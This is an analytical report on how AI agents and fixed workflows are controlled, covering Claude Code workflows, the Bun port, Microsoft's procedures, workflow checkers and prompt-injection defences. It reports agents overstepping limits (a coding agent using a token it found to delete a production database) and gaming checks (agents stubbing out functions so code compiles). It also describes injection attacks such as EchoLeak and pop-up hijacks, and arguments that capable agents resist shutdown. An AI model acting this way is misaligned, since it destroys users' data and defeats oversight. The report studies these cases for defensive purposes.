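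Anthropic attributes the move to dynamic workflows to the models' ability. Developers could already write workflow scripts by hand, but a script that must cover every case tends to be generic. Anthropic says that with Claude Opus 4.8, the model became intelligent enough to write one for the task at hand. The company had built special harnesses for research, security analysis and code review, and it now presents dynamic workflows as a way to handle such work without them.

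Coding products dropped the fixed sequence that Agentless used in 2024, as people often expect builders to do when models improve. Claude Code has since partly returned to fixed steps, because a better model made it practical to put them around the agent loop again. The motive was not to save money, as Anthropic warns that these workflows use substantially more tokens than an ordinary session. The workflows in AgentOrch, by contrast, run without further model calls.

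### Who approves a script, and what its subagents may do

Before a run, Claude Code can show the user the planned phases and offer the script for reading or editing. Whether it does so depends on the session's permission mode:

| Permission mode | When a person approves the script |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic acceptance of file edits | Before every run, unless the user has waived this for a named workflow in that project |
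| Auto | Before the first launch only, or never if the user has switched on "ultracode", which lets Claude decide when to write workflows |
| Bypass permissions | Never |
| Runs that another program starts | No prompt; the session's permission rules apply |

Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* recommends auto mode for the best experience. In this mode, once the user approves one script, Claude Code starts all later ones without asking, including those Claude has yet to write. The main safeguard is a classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that it reviews each tool call before it runs. The classifier doesn't treat a script's instructions to a subagent as requests from the user, so Claude can't authorise an action by writing it into the script.

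Even a user who reads the whole script approves only an outline of what the agents will do. In the refund review, nobody knows beforehand how many refusals the first subagent will find or which records the others will open. The user can pause or stop the run, and may have to answer permission prompts from individual agents, but can't approve one stage before the next begins. A user who wants to approve stages individually has to run each one as a separate workflow.

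Subagents follow the user's permission rules and inherit the session's mode if it is bypass, auto or accept-edits. A rule that forbids a tool applies in every mode. In June 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs* quoted an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, which stated that a workflow's subagents always ran in accept-edits mode, where only limited file editing is allowed without approval. The security company's tests showed that they inherited the session's mode instead. A user who had turned off permission checks and trusted the documentation could have given dozens of agents free use of the command line. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI vendors and benefits from such findings, but Anthropic's current documentation matches its finding.

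Typing the word "ultracode" starts a workflow. Another weakness of versions before 2.1.210 was that the word also worked in text from outside, such as a stranger's comment on a code change that other software relayed into the conversation. This resembles prompt injection, but it didn't require fooling the model, because the software around the model treated the word as a command. The keyword now works only when a person types it.

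If a run goes well, the user can press a key to save its script as a command, either privately or in the project's folder, where everyone with a copy of the project can run it. The command accepts new input, so the shop could use the same script for next month's refusals. Claude wrote the script for one task, but for later tasks it is a program written in advance. When people share a script more widely, Shihipar and Bidasaria suggest telling Claude to treat it as a template, which lets the model decide some of the control flow again.

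The four questions from the opening section therefore get different answers for the script and for the agents it starts:

| Question | The script | The subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the control flow? | Claude, with any edits the user makes | Claude, one action at a time |
| When did it become fixed? | Before the run, and for a saved script before the task arrived | Only as each step runs |
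| Which actions may it take? | Starting agents and combining their results | Whatever the session's permissions allow |
| When must a person approve? | Before every run, once or never | Before some actions or none |

Claude Code is an agent that can write workflows whose steps are carried out by agents. Claude, rather than a developer, writes the script that sets out the steps. According to Anthropic's documentation, the script decides what happens next, but this is true only of the outline, because the agents decide how to carry out each step. With ultracode on, Claude may also run several workflows in a row, for instance one to understand some code, one to change it and one to check the change.

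### The port of Bun

Anthropic's main example of dynamic workflows is the rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. Claude Code runs on Bun, and Anthropic bought the company behind it in December 2025. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the port took eleven days from first commit to merge and produced roughly 750,000 lines of Rust, which passed 99.8% of the existing tests. Anthropic added that the code was not yet in production.

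*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives a fuller account. Sumner started with 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files and used about 50 workflows, with up to 64 agents working at once. He puts the cost at around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or about 31 cents per line of Zig, and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Most of the workflows shared one pattern: one agent wrote or fixed some code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

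Sumner supervised the agents during the eleven days. He spent three hours discussing the translation rules with Claude before it wrote any code, then tried the process on three files. Two minutes into the full run, agents began overwriting one another's work with commands meant for a single programmer, so he had Claude ban those commands in the workflow. Later, when he wanted every part of the program to compile, agents replaced troublesome functions with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject long comments defending a workaround, and the practice stopped within hours.

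Both fixes were instructions to the agents, which the models could in principle have ignored. For tests that might use up the machine's memory, Sumner decided he "needed stronger isolation than 'please'" and used the operating system to set hard limits. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

For most of the eleven days, he read the workflows' output and had Claude edit the loops when something went wrong. But the agents also worked alone for long stretches. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that they fixed compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 one morning while the team slept.

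Sumner merged the code on 14 May, once it had passed all the tests on all six supported platforms. (Anthropic's figure of 99.8% may come from an earlier count.) Several things have happened since:

- Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June. Willison confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the program on his own computer.
- Prisma, a company that hosts software, also put it into production. It found the Rust version better than the stable release under its own conditions, but warned that some of the code still needed auditing.
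- By July, Sumner's team had found and fixed 19 errors that the port had introduced.
- On 20 August, Bun (2026) released version 1.4, the first stable version in Rust.

One of the 19 errors shows how code can pass the tests and still be wrong. In Zig, a line that checked a result also added a file to a list. The Rust line looked the same, but Rust leaves this kind of check out of release builds, so those builds never added the file. Debug builds, which programmers use for testing, kept the line and worked properly.

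Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) how a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code could justify shipping a million lines that nobody had reviewed. His objection is sound if the aim was code without bugs, but a port only has to behave like the old program, and the tests, which make over a million individual checks, are good though incomplete evidence that it does. Sumner also read much of the code himself, so it is too strong to say that nobody had reviewed it. Kelley is not a neutral critic, since Bun had been one of the best-known users of Zig and relations had soured.

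In May, the Dutch trade site Techzine reported a more specific complaint in *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*. Critics claimed that someone had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner writes that the team didn't skip or delete any tests, but this doesn't rule out alterations.

Kelley is more clearly right that the improvements in Bun 1.4 are weak evidence for the port. Bun reports up to 35% lower memory use and 50% faster start-up on Linux, but it credits much of its progress to a new way of allocating memory and other work that had little to do with changing languages. Some benefits do come from Rust. A program that built the same project 2,000 times used 6,745 MB of memory under the last Zig version and 609 MB under the new one, after a repair that the team had tried in Zig but had not felt confident enough to merge. Not everyone was persuaded by the port,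 and OpenNET's *Представлены Buz и Cruller, форки JavaScript-платформы Bun, продолжающие развитие на языке Zig* describes two projects that continue the old Zig code. The developer of one opposes the use of AI but is using it to clean up that code, which he considers too large to sort out by hand.

The port is strong evidence that a model-written workflow can take a very large job to production under the right conditions, which Gergely lists as a motivated engineer who knows the code, an extremely robust test suite and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing the result. Few office tasks have a million automatic checks. The insurance agents that Pan and colleagues describe would gain much less from the same loop, because their mistakes are discovered only when a patient's approval is delayed.

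### Microsoft turns agent runs into fixed procedures

Microsoft's cloud business has a system that deals with faults in its network, tens of thousands of them a month. Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, begins from the complaint that an agent which solves a problem on Monday must work it out again on Tuesday, at the same cost and perhaps with a worse result. His remedy is to let agents find a solution and then convert it, step by step, into a procedure that runs without them. The system has three types of procedure:

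| Type | How it runs | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-led | A model investigates freely within limits, but a person must approve any change to the network | 10,000 to 50,000 |
| Hybrid | Code fixes the steps, and a model only interprets, classifies or summarises | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Deterministic | Code does everything | 0 |

The last type runs without a language model, so it is ordinary automation like engineers have written for decades, except that the procedure is derived from a successful agent run. Software goes through the run's record of tool calls, identifies the conditions the agent acted on, and replaces details such as device names with variables.

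An agent handles each new kind of fault first. By default, a procedure becomes hybrid after at least ten successful runs with no safety violations, provided that at least 90% of the runs took the same actions, all the automatically generated tests pass, and no person has recently overridden it. It becomes deterministic after at least 50 successful hybrid runs, provided that the model's classifications were at least 99% consistent, the rules that replace the model cover every variation seen so far, and a person has reviewed the final logic. With one classification per run, a single disagreement in 50 runs lowers consistency to 98%, so a procedure with only 50 runs qualifies only if there were no disagreements.

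The system automatically demotes a procedure, moving it back towards the agent, if the procedure fails, violates a safety rule or stops passing its tests. Malik describes a deterministic procedure that broke when new firmware changed the format of a command's output. The system made it hybrid again so that a model could read the new format, and promoted it after a series of clean runs.

At launch, agents led nearly all runs. Eight months later, about 45% of runs were deterministic, 30% were hybrid and 25% were agent-led. Excluding the deterministic runs, which did not use a language model, agents led about 45% of the rest. A survey of the company's language-model systems would probably record that higher share, because finished deterministic procedures no longer count as AI.

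The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled, so total spending fell by about 40% or more. Malik concedes that this isn't a controlled comparison, but the figures fit together. At the middle of his token ranges, an agent-led run uses 30,000 tokens and a hybrid run 3,000. The new mix then averages

0.45 × 0 + 0.30 × 3,000 + 0.25 × 30,000 = 8,400 tokens,

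which is 72% less than 30,000. The change in the mix could therefore account for the whole saving. About nine tenths of the remaining tokens go to the agent-led quarter, and these runs are the hardest to convert, because they include the faults that don't recur.

Malik's rule for granting autonomy also differs from Anthropic's reasoning. Shihipar and Bidasaria let the model write workflows because it had become capable enough. Malik's system grants autonomy to each procedure based on that procedure's own record, and using a better model does not increase it.

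### Does every promotion keep the system as safe?

Malik argues that promotion never reduces safety, based on a comparison of the three types on four properties. All three keep full records. Reproducibility rises from about 50% to 90% and then to 100%. To limit damage, the first type relies on a person's approval, the second on automatic checks of each action, and the third on logic that engineers can examine before it runs. After promotion, compliance with rules no longer depends on a person being present.

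These are real advantages in how a procedure works, but they don't measure how often it does harm. A deterministic procedure with a wrong rule is reproducible and makes the same mistake every time, like the refund code that reads the first of two delivery dates.

The thresholds also provide less evidence than they seem to. If a procedure violates a safety rule in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

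p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs in a row | Highest plausible violation rate | Chance that a procedure with violations in one run in 20 gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 26% | 60% |
| 50 | about 6% | 8% |
| 300 | about 1% | almost none |

Ten clean runs therefore can't distinguish a safe procedure from one that breaks a rule every fourth time. The true rates are probably much lower than these limits, because the other conditions for promotion also filter out bad procedures, and both thresholds are minimums. Raising the thresholds would cause little delay for common faults, since with tens of thousands of incidents a month, a common fault could supply 300 runs quickly. A rare fault might take years, but the agent could reasonably keep handling it, since a procedure that seldom runs saves little money.

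The clean runs also happen under different conditions from the runs that follow. While an agent leads, a person approves every change, and the expectation of review may help keep the record clean. Malik's ban on recent overrides helps by blocking a procedure that people have had to correct, but it doesn't address harmful changes that the approver missed.

Demotion has a similar blind spot. The firmware change caused an obvious failure, which the system could detect. If the new format had put a different number where the old one used to be, the code might have read it and acted on it without raising an error. The agent's checks in *NeuroPilot* could catch silent losses of this kind, so the agent-led version may be safer when a fault is silent, and the claim that safety never falls doesn't hold in general. Malik does accept that the system can promote a procedure too early, after too few cases.

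Across the whole system, fewer than 5% of repairs were unnecessary, and none had an effect that customers could see. The right test would compare that rate for the same kind of fault before and after each promotion.

### Limiting authority without scripting every step

Microsoft's hybrid type restricts both the order of the steps and what the model may do, but a company can impose one restriction without the other. In a conversation that Lorica reports, Nick Ung of the ride-hailing company Lyft warned that heavily scripted workflows can prevent agents from handling situations their developers didn't foresee. Lyft sends sensitive matters such as fraud and safety to people, but it doesn't prescribe every step its support agents take. The staff who review support tickets write the instructions for agents that handle simple problems. Engineers supply the tools, review the instructions before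 release and run automatic checks for mistakes such as references to nonexistent tools.

Lorica finds firm limits of this kind across many industries, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. At the electricity company Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations for planning the grid, and engineers review the results and make the decisions. DBS Bank divides the work further, using chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare its credit memos, but people remain responsible for the final analysis.

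## Program analysis and incident reports: what fixed control flow prevents

Malik's claim that promotion never reduces safety relies partly on engineers being able to examine a fixed procedure before it runs. Software can do some of this work. The steps of a fixed workflow and the connections between them form a graph, which a program can search for faults without calling a model or accessing customer records.

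Chen, Li and colleagues (not the team behind *NeuroPilot*) describe a checker of this kind, called APSIS, in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (November 2026). APSIS reads workflows from six frameworks, which are code libraries and visual editors that developers use to connect model calls and tools.

### A loop with no exit

The main example is a research pipeline with three steps and three connections:

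```
research -> analyze
analyze  -> verify
verify   -> analyze
```

"Verify" always returns to "analyze" and neither step leads to the end of the workflow, so the two run in a loop until somebody stops them, although each connection looks sensible on its own. LangGraph, the framework in the example, accepts this workflow without an error.

APSIS finds the fault as follows:

1. It lists the steps and connections in the workflow that the developer's code has built.
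2. For each step, it works out which other steps a run could get to from there.
3. It groups the steps that lead back to one another. "Analyze" and "verify" form a group, but "research" stays outside it because no connection returns there.
4. It reports any group without a suitable exit.

The repair adds a second connection from "verify" to the end, for runs in which the check succeeds. APSIS treats every listed branch as possible, so its result holds whichever one the model takes.

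An exit that depends on the model's verdict is still weaker than one that code enforces, because a verifier that always finds fault would keep the loop running. APSIS reported a similar loop in the open-source project CopilotKit. The loop had no limit of its own and ended only when the model set a flag.

Chen and colleagues present the research pipeline as a real incident that cost $47,000, but the evidence for it is weak. Their source is Anhaia's blog post *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, which retells a story from Medium. Anhaia describes four agents that sent each other messages for eleven days, but Chen and colleagues' example has three steps, so their code is probably a reconstruction. If the original agents decided for themselves when to send a message, a graph might not have shown the fault.

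### How many faults a checker can find

Chen and colleagues collected 861 problem reports from the public issue trackers of 13 frameworks and classified 783 of them as workflow bugs. They counted a bug only if it came from how the workflow was put together and software could detect it without running the workflow. Such bugs are common enough to study, but because the count excludes bad model output and configuration problems, it doesn't show how common they are relative to a model's mistakes.

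About a quarter of the bugs, like the loop, are visible in the graph's shape. To find the rest, a checker also needs information about how each step behaves. In an example workflow from the chipmaker NVIDIA, several steps run in parallel and write to the same list of summaries. The connections are correct, but the developers hadn't specified how to merge simultaneous entries, so one summary could overwrite another or the run could crash. APSIS found the omission because it records the merging rule for each shared list.

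For a test, Chen and colleagues took 135 faulty workflows from their collection, each with its repaired version:

| Method | Faulty versions reported | Repaired versions wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| The frameworks' own checks | 0% | 0% |
| CodeQL, a general code checker | 7% | 3% |
| CodeQL, extended to read the graphs | 17% | 6% |
| Three language models, each asked to find bugs | 77% to 88% | 49% to 67% |
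| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

The 84% is APSIS's recall. Its precision was 91%, meaning that 91% of its warnings concerned a faulty version. Half of the workflows in the test were faulty, and precision would be lower if fewer were. If only 100 in every 1,000 had such a bug, APSIS would find 84 of them and raise about 73 false alarms, so only slightly more than half of its warnings would be right. Many teams would accept this many false alarms because a check takes less than a second.

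The recall may also be lower on other bugs, because the test seems to contain a disproportionate number of easy ones. Rules about shape alone found 50% of the test bugs, although only a quarter of the 783 are visible in the shape. Better evidence comes from more than 40 open-source projects outside the collection, where APSIS found 36 previously unreported bugs. Maintainers have fixed 33 and confirmed the other three.

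### What the graph leaves out

A workflow's graph can be correct even when the model makes a wrong judgment inside a step. In the fixed refund workflow, a checker could confirm that every path to the payment passes through the 30-day test, but not that the model extracted the right order number from the customer's letter. If the model gets the number wrong, the workflow still runs every step in order, but for someone else's purchase.

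A step-by-step agent's graph contains little more than the agent loop. A checker can list the tools and confirm that the loop has a turn limit. But it can't confirm that the agent looks up an order before paying a refund, because the loop lets the agent call the tools in any order.

Developers can restore part of the control-flow graph. Agent Script, for example, lets code hide the refund tool until the date check has passed. A checker can then verify that rule, while the model still directs the rest of the conversation.

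### Checking a workflow that a model has just written

Software can check a model-written workflow before launch because the complete program already exists. In the AgentOrch experiments, ordinary checks could catch most of the faults that stopped workflows from running. But a workflow that runs may still do something it shouldn't.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check for that. They build on CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind in which a model turns each user's request into a short program. CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of every state that a run could pass through, then uses a model checker, a standard tool for verifying software and hardware, to test rules against all paths through the map. A rule for the refund shop could be

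AG(pay_refund ⇒ approval_requested)

where AG means "on every path, at every point". If some path reaches the payment without a request for approval, the checker returns that path as a counterexample. CaMeLoT describes it in plain language to the model, which then rewrites the program.

In one test, a user asked the system to disconnect a computer without approval, saying that a colleague suspected it had been hacked and that time was short. The model wrote a program to do so, and the checker rejected it before any tool ran. CaMeLoT also caught all seven unsafe programs that Nikolaou and colleagues had written by hand. This shows that the method works but not how often it would help, because the same people wrote the rules and the programs that broke them.

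Some rules can't be tested in advance because they depend on facts that exist only during the run, such as who can open a shared file at that moment. For this reason, CaMeLoT could not fully reproduce 6 of the 28 security rules in the original CaMeL. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also objects that Python, the language of CaMeL's programs, is hard to analyse because its variables can change type and errors can change which steps run. Nikolaou and colleagues largely avoid this problem by accepting only a subset of Python without open-ended loops.

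A similar check should be possible for the scripts that Claude Code writes, but it would cover less because those scripts mostly start agents. It could verify that an agent reviews each refused refund, but not what the agent does during the review. Proving that no agent pays a refund without approval would require information about which tools each agent has permission to use.

### Fixing the steps before reading untrusted text

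Developers can't inspect the text of a prompt injection beforehand, because it arrives during the run in an email or a web page. They can, however, settle the order of actions before the model reads any such text. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) turn this into a general principle: once a model has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to set off a harmful action. They describe six designs that follow it:

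- Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
- Plan-then-execute: the model lists its tool calls first, and software then carries out only those.
- Map-reduce: a separate model call reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no.
- Dual LLM: one model plans and has tools but never sees untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools.
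- Code-then-execute: the planning model writes a complete program. CaMeL uses this design.
- Context minimization: software deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply.

For example, a user might ask an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager. The plan has two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the manager. If an outsider has hidden instructions in a meeting invitation, those instructions can't add a step or change the recipient. The fixed refund workflow has the same protection, because its developers chose the steps before the customer's letter arrived.

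CaMeL also labels each piece of data with its source and with the people allowed to see it, and checks those labels at every tool call. A rule might forbid the program from sending a private file to an address that came from an outsider's email.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs for systems that plan first. Dongol compares the real system with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but whose model never obeys injected text. An attacker can learn nothing more from the real system than from the imaginary one if the software permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call, and does so before the model first reads untrusted text. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that when the model obeys doesn't depend on private data. It covers only leaks, not harmful actions that reveal nothing.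 It doesn't apply to agents that choose each call as they go, because they have no plan to compare against.

In one of Dongol's examples of a human checkpoint, a user approves a reply, but the software records only that the next message may go out. An injected message can then go out under that approval and carry private data to the attacker. To prevent this, the software has to tie the approval to the exact message. Similarly, a shop's staff should approve a $90 refund for order 4417 rather than just "a refund".

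### What injected text can still change

With a fixed plan, injected text can't change which actions the system takes, but it can change their content. In the calendar example, it can still rewrite the email that the manager receives. If the manager's own assistant then reads that email, the injected text could influence that assistant too.

Injected text can also influence which of the planned branches a run takes. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. If a plan includes a branch for closing pop-up windows, a misleading pop-up on a web page could get the system to click on an advertisement while still following the plan. Foerster and colleagues tried two defences based on cross-checking what the model had seen, and found attacks that got past both.

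The protection can fail altogether when one agent passes text to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database, another summarised the result, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. The third agent received the summary as part of its instructions, so it treated the summary as trusted. Text hidden in the database got the agent to also send a message to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving each agent two inputs, one for instructions and one for data that its planning model never sees.

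Scripts like the refund review can have the same weakness. If the script copies a customer's complaint into a subagent's instructions, the subagent may obey a command in the complaint, even though the order of the script's steps never changes. Running agents with powerful tools in a fixed order doesn't satisfy the principle in *Design Patterns*, because each agent still chooses its actions after reading the text.

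### The cost in completed tasks

A plan made before the system reads any data can't account for unexpected results, so protected systems finish fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the difference on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating instructions from data lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. Most of the failures occurred because the need for a step became clear only from an earlier step's result. The written workflows in AgentOrch have much the same limitation.

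These experiments left out CaMeL's rules about data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a test in which CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks with the rules switched on. Another design, Randori, completed roughly twice as many with its own checks always on, so a system can protect data without failing that many tasks.

Foerster and colleagues report that their system keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance on computer-use tasks, counting a task as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the figure was 28%. The plans need about 40 branches each, compared with four for simpler office tasks, because the planning model has to allow for windows and pop-ups it can't see.

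Limiting permissions may reduce task completion less than fixing the plan does. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a layer of software that restricts each tool call lowered completion by 8.6 points when the researchers simulated a person approving certain actions. The tasks were different, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 13.4 or 21.6 points. The software missed 14 injected actions because they were the same type as the user's task. If the user has asked the agent to change a scheduled payment, a rule that allows such changes won't stop the agent from changing the wrong one.

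How much security developers get in return depends on the attacker. Without CaMeL, the attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' main security test succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. In this test, a company with the newest models would lose many completed tasks to prevent very few attacks. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and real attackers adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which people found successful attacks on every leading model they tried. A fixed plan guarantees that injected text can't add a step, even when the attack is new, whereas a low success rate on known attacks doesn't ensure that a model will resist new ones. That guarantee is probably worth the lost tasks for routine jobs with access to money or private data. A fixed plan is harder to justify for open-ended work, where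 the useful steps depend on what the agent finds.

### Three incidents compared

The best-documented recent failure of a coding agent happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some login details didn't match. It searched for a way to delete a storage volume and found an access token in an unrelated file. It then sent Railway, the company's hosting provider, a single command that took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups stored with it.

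Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on the main facts. The token gave access to everything in the account, and Railway's API deleted the volume at once, although people who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab lists three narrower kinds of access and concedes that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane and Railway each have an interest in blaming the other, but both accept that the token, which Crane had created to manage web addresses, could do far more than that job required.

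Crane also quotes a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence about the cause, since the model wrote it afterwards in reply to his question, but it fits his point that the safety rules existed only as text in the model's instructions.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a more bounded product. Copilot searches a user's mail and documents for relevant passages, adds them to the prompt, and has a model write an answer. A single email from an outsider could get Copilot to reveal private data without any action by the user. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* explains that the attack had to get past several defences in turn, including a classifier meant to detect prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished a repair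 in May, and Aim Labs published its report on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had used the flaw in a real attack.

In a third, milder case, the coding agent Devin kept trying for more than a day to finish a deployment task that it couldn't complete. Chen and colleagues cite this case from a January 2025 report by Answer.AI, whose staff spent a month testing Devin.

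| | PocketOS | EchoLeak | Devin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the steps | The model, one action at a time | Mostly developers: search, then answer | The model, one action at a time |
| What the system could do | Anything in the company's hosting account | Read private mail and files, and write a reply that could carry data out | Use computing time and paid services |
| Missing checkpoint | Approval for the deletion, or time to undo it | A check on data leaving the company | A limit after which a person had to decide |

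### Was the control flow at fault, or the permissions?

Chen and colleagues call the Devin and PocketOS failures "workflow bugs", meaning flaws in a workflow's control and coordination. That description fits the Devin failure. A limit on time or spending, which is a form of fixed control flow around the agent, would have ended the run and returned the unfinished task to a person sooner.

It fits PocketOS less well. Chen and colleagues mention an over-privileged credential as part of the cause, but their study leaves out configuration problems, and the scope of a token is arguably one of those. APSIS has a rule against coordinating steps that hold their own tools, but it wouldn't have helped here, because the agent used a general command and a token it found in a file, neither of which appears in a graph as a tool for deleting databases.

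Several different changes could have prevented the loss:

- Fixed steps would have worked if none of them was a deletion. But Cursor's users want an agent that can investigate unexpected problems, and nobody could write those steps in advance.
- A token limited to web addresses would have worked whatever the agent decided.
- Human approval might have worked. The agent took the volume for part of the test environment, and a person who saw only its identification code could have made the same mistake.
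- A 48-hour delay would have made the deletion reversible. Railway has since introduced one.

A faulty fixed script with the same token would have deleted the database just as fast. Excessive permissions were therefore the main cause, though the agent design made them more dangerous. A script uses the credentials its developers give it, but an agent that can read files and run commands may use any credential it finds. Developers can easily underestimate an agent's real permissions, which include every password and token it can reach.

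The EchoLeak attack did not require Copilot to choose a series of actions, so a fixed order of steps was no defence. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, attributes such flaws to the combination of access to private data, exposure to an outsider's text, and a way to send data out. A fixed workflow can have all three. *Design Patterns* addresses this by also requiring that a model's output, including any links in it, be unable to leak data.

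### Why incident reports give no failure rates

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of runs, and incident reports supply neither. Suppose the press reports 20 serious failures of agents and 5 of fixed workflows. If the agents ran a million times and the workflows 100,000 times, the workflows failed more than twice as often per run. Nobody publishes the number of runs for all systems of either kind.

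The count of failures is incomplete too. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. A company that quietly restores its data has no reason to write such a post, and a workflow that refuses valid refunds for a month is less newsworthy than an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds. Researchers' reports are selective in a different way, because researchers look for flaws in widely used products like Copilot.

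These gaps carry over into incident databases. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page links the PocketOS deletion to three separate reports, so counting reports would count the deletion three times. Early accounts also go out of date. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) mentions significant data loss, but Crane and Railway have both since said the data was restored.

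The bug reports behind APSIS have the same limitation. Microsoft's Agent Framework accounts for 214 of the 783 bugs and Langflow for only 59. Yet Langflow has about 13 times as many GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity. The difference may reflect how carefully each project's users report problems as much as how many problems they have.

Companies that log every run could publish real rates. Microsoft's figure for unnecessary network repairs, fewer than 5%, is one because it is based on a known total. Comparing designs would require such rates for agents and workflows doing the same job with the same permissions.

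## What mixed systems mean for safety research

Much AI safety research concerns systems far more capable than the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Researchers have to make assumptions about the form these systems will take, and most start from one of two pictures. In the services picture, advanced AI consists of many bounded services that people combine, while in the agent picture it consists of systems that pursue goals over long periods with little supervision. Today's mixed systems fit neither picture well, so it isn't obvious which safety results apply to them.

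### The services picture and the agent picture

K. Eric Drexler set out the view of AI as services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He objects that studies of superintelligence usually imagine AI as the mind of a rational agent, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He would rather ask how developers produce AI systems and what tasks those systems perform. He expects AI systems to automate human tasks gradually but potentially thoroughly.

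*AI Services (CAIS)*, on the forum LessWrong, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a translation service takes a document, returns a translation and stops. Drexler holds that general intelligence can be a property of a whole collection of such services, including some that develop new services.

The agent picture comes mostly from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). They ask what a very capable planner would do with almost any goal. It would fail if somebody switched it off or changed its goal, and it would usually do better with more money, computing power and information. It therefore has a reason to resist shutdown, protect its goal and gather resources, even if nobody asked it to. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because very different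 final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite Bostrom in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) when they criticise the habit of treating AI like a separate species.

Safety research that starts from either picture relies on three assumptions:

| | Services picture | Agent picture |
|---|---|---|
| Who combines the parts? | People choose the services and connect them | The agent uses whatever helps it reach its goal |
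| Do goals and memory persist? | No, they end with the task | Yes, and the agent may defend them |
| How long does a system run unsupervised? | For one bounded task | Long enough to carry out a strategy of its own |

A researcher who accepts the left column will worry about how people connect and use the services, while one who accepts the right column will worry about what goals the agent pursues and whether it hides them.

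### Do tools tend to become agents?

Some people hoped to avoid the dangers of agents by building only "tool AIs", which answer questions while people approve and carry out every action. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this approach won't last. The first reason is that a person who has to carry out every action slows the system down, so a competitor who lets the AI act will do better. The second is that choosing actions well also makes a system more intelligent, because the same skill lets it choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up.

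*Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, adds what it calls a somewhat weaker argument. If a person asks a tool for the best plan that uses the resources at hand, that plan may well give the AI more to do, because the AI is itself an unusually good resource. A harmless example is when Claude writes scripts in Claude Code that assign work to more agents.

Drexler accepts that people will build agents. In a passage quoted on the EA Forum, he calls them "a class of service-providing products" and denies only that they are a natural or necessary engine of progress. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he describes the importance of agent-focused concerns as "assumed, not debated". The disagreement is therefore over whether developers need agents to reach very high capability or could reach it with bounded services.

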